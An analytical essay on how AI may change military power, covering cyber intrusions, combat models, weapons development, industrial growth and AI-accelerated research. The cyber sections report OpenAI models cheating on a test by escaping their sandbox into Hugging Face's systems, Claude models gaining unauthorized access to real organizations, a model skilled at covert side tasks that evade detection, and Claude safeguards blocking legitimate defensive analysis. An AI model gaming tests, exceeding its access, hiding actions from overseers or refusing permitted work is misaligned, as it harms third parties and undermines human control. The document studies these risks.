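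The most striking intrusion since then was an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Several of its models, trying to cheat on a test, used a zero-day to break out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at Georgia Tech, uses the case in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* to argue that AI attackers are noisy. The models took 17,600 actions in four days, about one every 20 seconds, and Hugging Face's own AI agents soon noticed. When the company tried to analyze the attack with Claude models, their safeguards blocked the work, so it used Chinese open-weight models instead.

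However, the models had no instructions to hide, so the episode is weak evidence about what they could do if told to avoid detection. It is better evidence that controlling them is a military problem too, since nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the disclosure and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. Models from Google and Meta did similar things that summer. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), most of these intrusions used basic means, such as exposed login details. During a crisis, a commander would find it hard to explain why an agent had entered a neutral country's hospital network without being told to.

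Deliberate attacks have become more common too. In November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and that the tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker didn't already have. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. So far, publicly known attacks fit the skeptics' view that change is gradual much better than the Zero Energy results do.

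### The race to repair software

Finding flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. Burdette and his co-authors at RAND examine cyber offense and defense as one of four competitions that AI may change. They conclude that AI may favor the defense in the long run but that the time before software is repaired will be dangerous. Their long-run argument is that a software company has the source code and can search it for flaws before anyone else sees the product. If the company's search is as good as the attacker's, the attacker will find little that the company has not already fixed. Once every user has repaired a flaw, attackers have to find a new one.

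Repairs on this scale have begun. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. He also said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

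A repair protects only those who install it, though, and attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was. Suppose that every 30 days, half of the users who still lack the repair install it. If attackers need 30 days to work out an attack from the repair, half of the users are still exposed when the attack is ready. If AI cuts that time to one day, about 98 percent are still exposed. Faster discovery can therefore leave users less safe for a while, even if the company always finds the flaw first. Weapons and industrial equipment are the worst case, since owners may wait years for a chance to take them out of service, and some old systems no longer have a maker to repair them.

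Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI favors attackers for now because defenders can't use it as freely. He starts from a researcher's maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems, which is often not true of defensive ones. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker loses an hour, but a defender's agent that crashes the same server may shut down a hospital, so someone has to authorize each change the defender's agent makes. The organizational premise therefore applies to cyber conflict too, but it limits defenders more than attackers.

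Maschmeyer agrees that attackers have an opportunity while defenders are slow to adopt AI, but he expects defenders to gain more in the end. He argues that AI is good at spotting patterns in large amounts of data, which defense depends on, but weak at the creativity and deception that state attacks require. He concludes that AI will make attacks more efficient but not much more effective, with the most sophisticated attacks improving least in effectiveness.

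Irregular's flat scores on evasion support Maschmeyer, but his general claim about creativity and deception has held up less well. Zero Energy had no planted route, so the models had to come up with their own. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Those tasks require concealment, though they are not network intrusions. If evasion improves in the next generation of models the way exploitation did in the last one, much of Maschmeyer's case for a lasting defensive advantage would no longer hold, although the point about source code would remain.

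*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), by contrast, reaches no single answer about whether AI will favor attackers or defenders. It collects nine existing arguments that cyber conflict favors the attacker, nine that it favors the defender, and 48 about the character of cyber conflict. It then examines how each would change as AI advances and lists 44 expected changes. Agnosticism may be the most sensible position for a general, since the balance could favor the defender at a large cloud company and the attacker at a small firm that makes valves for submarines.

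### From break-ins to military effect

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, considers cyber operations the most plausible area for AGI to far outperform people, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenseless. Armed forces "air gap" their most critical systems, keeping them physically disconnected from other networks, and he sees no reliable way for even an AGI to get around this. He also notes that cyberattacks have done real damage but none has disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full capabilities.

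Attackers have crossed air gaps before. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, apparently got in on removable drives. An AI could make such attacks more common by finding the right contractor to deceive or by hiding flaws in equipment before delivery. But Stuxnet took years to prepare, and it hit one plant. A disarming attack would have to cross many gaps at once, and the attacker would need to know, before relying on it, that it had worked. Stuxnet therefore does not refute Weisiger's argument, which depends mainly on the word "reliable".

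A stronger reply is that a cyberattack can do an army great harm without disarming it. Railways, ports, fuel depots and parts suppliers mostly run on ordinary networks. If an attacker scrambled railway schedules during the week an armored division had to reach the front, the division's isolated command network would be of little use. Armies also give up some isolation when they adopt AI. Software like Maven is useful because it combines data from many sources, and each connection gives attackers another possible way in.

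In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) accepts that cyber operations have almost always been tactical and gives three reasons. Attackers have had trouble predicting the effects of their operations, secrecy rules have complicated the work, and there have never been enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. He argues that the shortage of experts was the most important limit and that AI agents will largely remove it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time in Zero Energy, attacks on a thousand similar networks would cost roughly $168,000 and half would be finished within 16 hours, which no human team could achieve.

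The other two limits are harder to remove. One is secrecy rules, which organizations set. The other is the difficulty of predicting effects, which requires knowledge that the target's owner hides, such as whether a power company keeps spare transformers or how fast its staff can switch to manual control. An agent inside the network could learn some of this and perhaps rehearse on a copy of the network, but it would have to avoid detection while gathering the information.

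AI's cyber skill has grown enormously, but there is little sign yet of a military result. The documented intrusions stole data from companies and public bodies or were accidents, and none affected a battle. That absence should not count for too much, because the models that beat Zero Energy had existed for only a few months by December 2026, and a state that had broken into an enemy's railways would probably hide its access until it needed it. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. The old record in Ukraine comes from a time when every sophisticated attack needed scarce human experts, so it is a poor guide to what a state with thousands of capable AI agents could do.

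### Old ciphers, elliptic curves and intelligence work

Breaking into networks is also one of the main ways states gather intelligence, so the same measurements are relevant to intelligence collection. In the campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025, Claude stole data and sorted it by its intelligence value. With this kind of sorting, a group that steals a huge number of files no longer needs a large team of linguists to find the few that matter.

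In the fall of 2026, people used general AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI users had solved most of the ciphers on it since mid-September.

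The other result concerns widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, a method for creating digital signatures. The National Security Agency had supplied the "seeds", long numbers from which anyone can derive the curves in the standards, without explaining where it got them. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness. Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that an internal Claude model had traced the seeds in less than half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result, which makes a backdoor much less plausible.

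Neither result breaks modern encryption. Old ciphers preserve patterns of the original language, such as how often each letter occurs, and people designed them to resist analysis by hand. A common modern cipher has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so a computer that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Tracing the seeds revealed how someone had produced a set of public numbers, but it did not expose anyone's private key. The search was also much smaller than it sounds, because if the clock counted whole seconds, a year would contain only about 32 million possible seeds. The hard part was guessing which generator the agency had used and how. A future model might find a mathematical shortcut through a modern cipher, but these results are not progress toward one.

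These results do provide some evidence about AI's ability to do research that requires patience and obscure knowledge, as intelligence analysis does. Human enthusiasts had worked on some of these puzzles for years. But solutions to both kinds of puzzle are unusually easy to check. A correctly solved letter turns into readable French, and the right generator reproduces the seeds digit for digit. An intelligence analyst who estimates how many missiles are in a tunnel gets no such confirmation, and agencies rarely publish how often their analysts are right, with or without AI.

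Theft has the same problem. Maschmeyer asks how an agent's handlers would find out if it failed to steal a document and wrote a convincing imitation instead. In the 2025 campaign, Claude's false login details failed as soon as someone tried them, but a false order of battle might go unnoticed until the fighting started.

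## Industry and weapons research: how intelligence becomes military power

An army needs weapons however good its intelligence about the enemy, and the campaign against Iran suggested that an army can run short of missiles before it runs short of targets. A much more capable AI might help by designing better weapons, speeding up production or getting more out of the weapons at hand. Nobody has such an AI yet, so most of the evidence comes from formal models. These can't predict what will happen, but they show which assumptions the answer depends on, and researchers can test a few of those against data.

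Burdette and his co-authors at RAND assume that AI has ended the shortage of brainpower and ask who would gain. They examine four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against delegated command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. They conclude that the US military should rely more on mass, deception and delegation.

### Three hundred fighters against 950 drones

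ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example in which quantity beats quality. An air force with 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft, loses to one with 950 cheaper drones.

This result comes from equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the time of the First World War. Let *A* be the number of fighters and *B* the number of drones. Each fighter destroys drones at a rate *a*, and each drone destroys fighters at a rate *b*:

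d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle. This is called the square law because a side's strength is its quality times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

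If *b* is 1 and *a* is 9, the fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500. When the last fighter is gone, the drones still have a strength of 92,500, so about 304 drones survive, the square root of that number.

ScienceBlog describes the fighters as killing nine enemies for every loss, but in this model that is true only when the two sides are equal in number. At 300 against 950, the fighters start by killing about 2.8 drones per loss (9 × 300/950), and the ratio gets worse as their numbers fall. If they killed nine for every loss throughout, they would destroy all 950 drones and lose only about 106 of their own.

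The break-even point is 900 drones, three times the number of fighters, because three is the square root of nine. Results change quickly around that point. With 850 drones instead of 950, the fighters would win and about 99 of them would survive.

The price of each aircraft also matters because it limits how many a country can buy. ScienceBlog reports that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost about 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 J-20s, or two-thirds of the price of 300. With equal budgets, the side with drones could overcome a quality advantage of less than about 22 to 1 (4.7²). Robotic aircraft are cheaper partly because they need no ejection seats or life support. An air force can also store them for years because they have no pilots who need flying hours.

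Burdette and his co-authors suggest that a ninefold edge is about the most anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent. They cite the German Me 262 jet of 1945, which had roughly that edge over the American P-51D Mustang. A single aircraft is weak evidence for such a limit, especially for weapons designed by an AI better than any human engineer. A 25-fold edge would beat a swarm of equal cost. The limit is more plausible if both sides have similar AI, since each could then copy or counter the other's designs.

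AI can also improve cheap weapons, as it has with drone guidance in Ukraine. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defense editor of The Economist, said that pilots with this guidance and about half an hour of training hit their targets more often than elite pilots without it. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) argues that large numbers of cheap, expendable drones could help the United States defeat a major power that has larger forces.

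### When numbers count for less

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) lists the main conditions the square law requires: both sides use direct fire, every unit is exposed to the enemy and able to shoot, and neither side receives reinforcements. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) explains that a linear law fits ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire better. Under a linear law, strength is quality times numbers, without squaring the numbers, so the result for the same two air forces is reversed.

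| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of 300 fighters | 810,000 | 2,700 |
| Strength of 950 drones | 902,500 | 950 |
| Result | Drones win, about 304 left | Fighters win, about 194 left |
| Drones needed to break even | 900 | 2,700 |
| Cost of those drones, compared with the fighters | 64% | 191% |

A real air battle would probably fall somewhere in between. The fighters might shoot from beyond the drones' range or catch them in small groups, leaving many of the drones unable to fire back. In the ChinaTalk interview, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz pointed out that communication between drones gives the enemy a signal to jam or hack, so an army may prefer drones that don't communicate. But drones that can't coordinate may waste several shots on one target, which reduces the benefit of having so many.

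More detailed swarm models show how much depends on such specifics. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), when the defenders' weapons fell below a certain range, the attacking swarm was as effective as one 10 to 100 times larger. This threshold was not obvious beforehand, because the formulas for the individual weapons were all smooth. The paper limits the finding to its own scenario. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) calculated how many defenders would be needed against 50 attackers with longer-range weapons. Three versions of the model gave answers of 21, 52 and 65. The lowest came from a version that calculated losses separately from movement, so destroyed defenders could go on herding the attackers.

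Records of real battles give limited help in choosing between combat models. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, has written about the "Base of Sand" problem, which is that these models rest on very little knowledge of how fighting works. In *Geek of the week*, an article on Lanchester, Davies expects success in future air campaigns to depend on numbers, persistence and technical quality, "probably in that order." That ranking is reasonable if Lanchester's square law roughly holds. ScienceBlog's claim that the cheaper swarm wins "every time" is too strong.

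### Decoys, sensors and delegated command

Burdette and his co-authors think abundant intelligence could help the side that hides as much as the side that searches. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that runs deception continuously. It would move decoys, time troop movements to gaps in satellite coverage, fake radio traffic and occasionally reveal real units to add to the confusion.

Part of their argument is mathematical. To build a picture of the battlefield, software has to decide which sensor reports refer to the same object. Ten reports can be grouped in about 116,000 ways, and 20 reports in about 52 trillion. The general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because airlines and delivery companies find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems every day. The other part of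 the argument, that even a superintelligence can't analyze information it doesn't have, is stronger. If a decoy looks the same as a launcher to every available sensor, no analysis of the sensor data can tell them apart.

Most decoys are not that good, so better sensors and software still matter. If 20 real launchers are hidden among 200 decoys, a system that classifies 90 percent of each correctly will flag 18 launchers and 20 decoys, and more than half of the missiles fired at these targets will be wasted. At 99 percent, it will flag about 20 launchers and only two decoys. To get 20 decoys flagged again, the hider would need 2,000 of the same quality or a smaller number of better ones.

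The war in Ukraine shows that large forces are already hard to hide. RAND researchers found that persistent surveillance was one of the factors that made attacks there harder for a side without control of the air. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) agrees that massing forces has become deadly but argues that drone swarms can restore the offensive if commanders have a clear plan for using them. He explores possible uses in Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics but does not test them. The advantage surveillance gives may well depend on what an army is trying to hide, since a few missile launchers are easier to conceal in a tunnel than an armored division.

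The same limit on information affects command. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected decisions to move up to senior leaders wherever those leaders could specify their judgment in advance. Burdette and his co-authors think that "mission command", in which senior officers set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them, will persist. However intelligent both become, front-line units and headquarters will each know things the other doesn't.

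This reasoning assumes that communications are imperfect. If they were perfect, a central AI could see whatever the unit saw, and the case for delegation would be much weaker. An enemy will try to block communications. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* warns that China plans to disrupt American decision networks with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes, and it recommends smaller staffs supported by AI agents.

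China may find delegation harder for political reasons. According to RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future ...* (2026), some Chinese military researchers favor mission command, but Beijing prefers centralized political control. Chinese leaders might delegate to AI agents if they trusted them more than their own officers, but that would require better methods for controlling AI than anyone has now.

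### How much faster could a new weapon arrive?

In an article for the Modern War Institute, US Navy engineering officer Sean Lavelle describes how armies get new weapons. An idea comes from observations on the battlefield, researchers establish the science behind it, engineers design a prototype, testers check it, and factories produce it. Lavelle thinks skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every stage. If AGI made it abundant, the limits would be laboratories, test ranges, factories and data from the field.

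His historical example is the Mustang fighter, whose early versions performed poorly at long range and high altitude. Pilots reported this, and engineers fitted the Merlin engine, which greatly improved the aircraft's performance. An AI might have proposed the new engine within minutes, but only after somebody had told it about the problem, and workers would still have had to build and install the engines.

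A simple formula shows how much the physical work matters. If thinking takes up a share *s* of development time and AI makes it *k* times faster, the new development time, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

As *k* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but the first stays the same, so development speeds up by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). If thinking takes 60 percent of the time, the limit is 2.5. A ten-year program would still take four years even if the thinking were instantaneous.

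| Share of time spent thinking | Overall gain if thinking is 10 times faster | Overall gain if thinking is 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 98% | 8.5 times | 34 times | 50 times |

Lavelle also writes that AGI could cut the time military innovation takes "from decades to mere weeks". His own argument makes that unlikely for most weapons. A 20-year program could shrink to ten weeks only if all the building and testing took less than ten weeks of the original 20 years.

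The share *s* differs greatly between weapons. It is probably high for a drone's guidance software, which engineers can change overnight and test the next morning, and low for a submarine. It may be higher still for AI research, where many experiments need only computers. The formula assumes that faster thinking leaves the physical work unchanged, but better simulations could, for example, reduce the number of test flights. If AI made thinking ten times faster and also halved the physical work, a program with *s* at 60 percent would finish 3.8 times faster instead of 2.2. An army might instead take the same time as before and develop a much better missile.

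None of these shares was measured, but studies of other fields suggest that the effect is real. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. These are the scientists' own impressions, but a growing backlog is what we would expect if Lavelle's argument is right.

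Software has a similar gap even though it needs no factory. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If we treat these figures as speed-ups of 2.8 and 1.3 times, the formula gives an *s* of about 36 percent, as if coding had been about a third of the work of releasing software.

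However, much of the other two-thirds is also thinking, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to build. Today's AI does less of that work, but a more capable system might do nearly all of it, so the software figures are a poor guide to what AGI could achieve. Test-firing a rocket motor is a more lasting obstacle because the test takes a fixed amount of time.

AGI's possible inventions are harder to model. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that breakthroughs could include materials that make aircraft harder to see on radar, batteries good enough for laser weapons, and sensors that find submarines, but that it is hard to know in advance which would come, or when. The host, Jordan Schneider, said he would believe in near-term effects on the battlefield once someone showed him a remarkable new material that could go into a weapon. That is a fair standard, and Horowitz's examples don't meet it because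 they are only possibilities.

### Robots that build robots

Lavelle wants the United States to build flexible factories before AGI arrives because he expects physical production to remain slow afterward. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AGI would remove the main limit on building factories, the supply of workers.

He argues first that an AI that could do every remote job could also operate industrial robots. These robots have been stronger and more precise than people for decades, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program each motion at great expense. Robot labor would also be cheap, since a $30,000 robot that replaced work costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it ran day and night. At present, a country that doubles its factories can't staff them. If factories could also make robot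 workers, a country could put most of its output into further growth, which would compound.

To estimate the speed, Binder used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it made all its own inputs. Binder found that physical output could double about once a year, even without new technology or superintelligence. This would require the stock of factories and robots to produce its own equivalent in about 17 months, with each new machine starting work immediately. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. If half of the output went to people instead of growth, the doubling time would be 20 months.

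Some evidence supports the first step, general models controlling machines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports tests in which general language models controlled a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. These results weaken Lavelle's claim that AI struggles with movement in the physical world, but they fall well short of an automated factory. A robot that succeeded at each step 96 percent of the time would finish a ten-step job without an error only about 66 percent of the time (0.96¹⁰). A simulation also leaves out many of the problems that occur with real parts.

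Some tasks may resist automation for longer. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The arithmetic is the same as in the formula for development time with *s* at 95 percent. Lavelle and Binder therefore disagree more about how much work machines will be unable to do than about the logic.

Binder's argument about raw materials is less convincing for a country at war. He argues that the world has enough minerals for a much larger economy, and that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large cost increases would slow growth only a little. But a rival can cut off a supply that is cheap and plentiful in peacetime, as China could with the batteries and rare earth minerals it sells to the United States. New mines and refineries could eventually replace the lost supply, but robots would have to build them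 first.

Davidson and MacAskill discuss far faster growth in *When will AI transform the physical world?* In the expansion they describe, AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally factories build things atom by atom. They also discuss a case for output that doubles every week. In a reply to *the industrial explosion* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that energy limits how fast a solar-powered, self-replicating factory could double. Weekly doubling would need technology that doesn't exist, so it has much less support than Binder's estimate, which uses known production methods.

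Industrial growth would also only partly ease Lavelle's bottleneck. A country with a hundred test ranges could test a hundred missile designs at once, but a 2,000-hour engine durability test would still take almost three months.

### What a two-year lead is worth

Binder applies his estimate to military competition and concludes that a state with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's production. More generally, if output doubles every *T* years, a two-year lead gives a state 2^(2/*T*) times its rival's production. That is four times if *T* is one year, 2.3 times if it is 20 months, and twice if it is two years.

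The factor would be even smaller at the start of the transition. Binder's model begins with today's economy, which has few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to make them quickly. In the model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. During the first doubling, a two-year lead would give the leader only about 1.4 times as much electricity as its rival.

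The calculation also assumes that both countries start with industries of the same size. If the leader started with half its rival's electricity, it would have only about 70 percent as much after two years of growth at that pace, even if the rival did not grow at all. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs but China may adopt AI faster. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* warns that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit without a plan for turning the lead into one.

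If a war began during those first years, both sides would fight mostly with weapons they already had. AGI could immediately help with software, deception and choosing targets, but a country that had neglected its missile factories would have to wait for the robots to build more factories.

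## Sudden change: when evidence from today would mislead

Most of the evidence so far describes AI that helps armies somewhat. If a threshold effect lies ahead, a possibility that Pruet and colleagues leave open, years of modest results would be little guide to what comes next, and it would be a mistake to expect somewhat better AI to help only somewhat more. But people who appeal to a threshold may mean different things by it, and they often shift between these meanings.

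Some people use "sudden change" to mean a capability jump, in which the models improve far more in a few months than their past progress suggested. Others mean an effect threshold, in which the models improve steadily but make little difference in war until they pass a certain level, just as a ladder is useless for climbing a wall until it reaches the top. Still others mean a last-step threshold, in which automating most of a job helps little while one slow human step remains, but helps a great deal once that step is gone. Test scores can reveal a capability jump but not a last-step threshold, because that threshold depends on how an army organizes its work.

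### Jumps in scores and jumps in ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) started the main debate about capability jumps. The paper defines an emergent ability as one that small models lack and large models have, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models of very different sizes did no better than chance, but even larger models did well.

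Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50 percent of the time scores about 3 percent. At 70 percent per digit it scores 17 percent, and at 90 percent, 59 percent, so steady progress on digits looks like a sudden leap in arithmetic. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave credit for near misses, the curves became much smoother.

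Their reply is stronger on forecasting than on practical use. An artillery crew can't use a five-digit grid reference with one wrong digit, so all-or-nothing scoring is right for the crew. Many emergent abilities therefore look like effect thresholds that people could have predicted with a finer measure.

The same problem affects newer tests. When Phan and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.2 used tools, and the earlier score was lower partly because Phan and colleagues had screened out questions that models of the time could answer.

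Even a fair comparison of the two scores would not show a jump. A common statistical model, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses to combine tests, gives the chance of a right answer as

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. If every question were equally difficult and ability rose at a constant pace from the first score to the second, the models would gain 25 points in the first half of those 22 months, reaching about 33 percent, and 41 points in the second half.

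The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are harder to dismiss. Besides the local smoothing conjecture, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems; Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. In early December, Anthropic posted a counterexample, found by an internal model, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence then less than a year old, had said that mathematics requiring novel insight was beyond general-purpose AI.

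A proof is another all-or-nothing result, and the public record doesn't show how close earlier models had come. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether ability jumped or rose gradually past the level these problems required. Either way, anyone who had treated the failures of 2025 as a limit on what machines can do would have been wrong.

Epoch AI looked for jumps more systematically, by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checking which best predicted later data left out of the fit. On three measures, progress had clearly accelerated. The curve that best described it had a one-off jump in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, showed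 no acceleration.

So there is decent evidence of at least one capability jump, though not a huge one. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can use those checks in training. The jump may be smaller in work that a program can't check this way, such as planning a campaign.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Capability jumps would become more likely if AI made AI research much faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether this was happening there, reviewing internal data and holding about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused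 perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

The main estimate comes from an index of test scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because its models are less tuned to such tests. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

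Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic is also about to sell shares, so it benefits from a reputation for rapid progress. However, METR took no payment, and it found more acceleration than Anthropic had admitted to. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

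Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. But in late November, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two companies may really differ, or they may have measured different things, so it is too early to treat a doubling as established across the industry.

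If METR is right about Anthropic, researchers' productivity there must have risen much more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose better algorithms used to supply half of all progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it requires nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, and perhaps ten times after several months, once researchers have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

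This arithmetic partly supports the skeptics. A tenfold increase in effective labor would have only doubled progress, because experiments still take computing power. Lavelle expects the same pattern in weapons development.

AI also seems to have done little of the most original research by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A single method is a small sample, but the result agrees with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

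Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lindsay objects to such forecasts, arguing that exponential extrapolations like the scenario *AI 2027* look scientific but depend on dubious assumptions, and that their "illusion of precision" serves people with reasons to exaggerate. He is right about the precision, since Cotra's range of four to nine comes from a simple assumed formula. Epoch AI also found that several accelerating curves fit its data about equally well, though such curves can lead to very different futures.

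But uncertainty about the curve is no reason to expect slow progress, because forecasters can also underestimate change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Mowshowitz also observes that the public models could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, with the old pace of progress before and after. The acceleration is clear only from the unreleased models. Armies mostly see the models that companies release, so a defense ministry could be surprised by a jump that engineers inside the company had watched build up for months.

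### Steady progress with sudden effects

Crossing an effect threshold doesn't require a surprising result in the laboratory. In a simulated air battle, 300 fighters beat a swarm of 850 cheaper drones but lost to 950, although the individual drones were the same. One OpenAI model never got through AISI's hardest cyber range, but its successor got through in every completed run.

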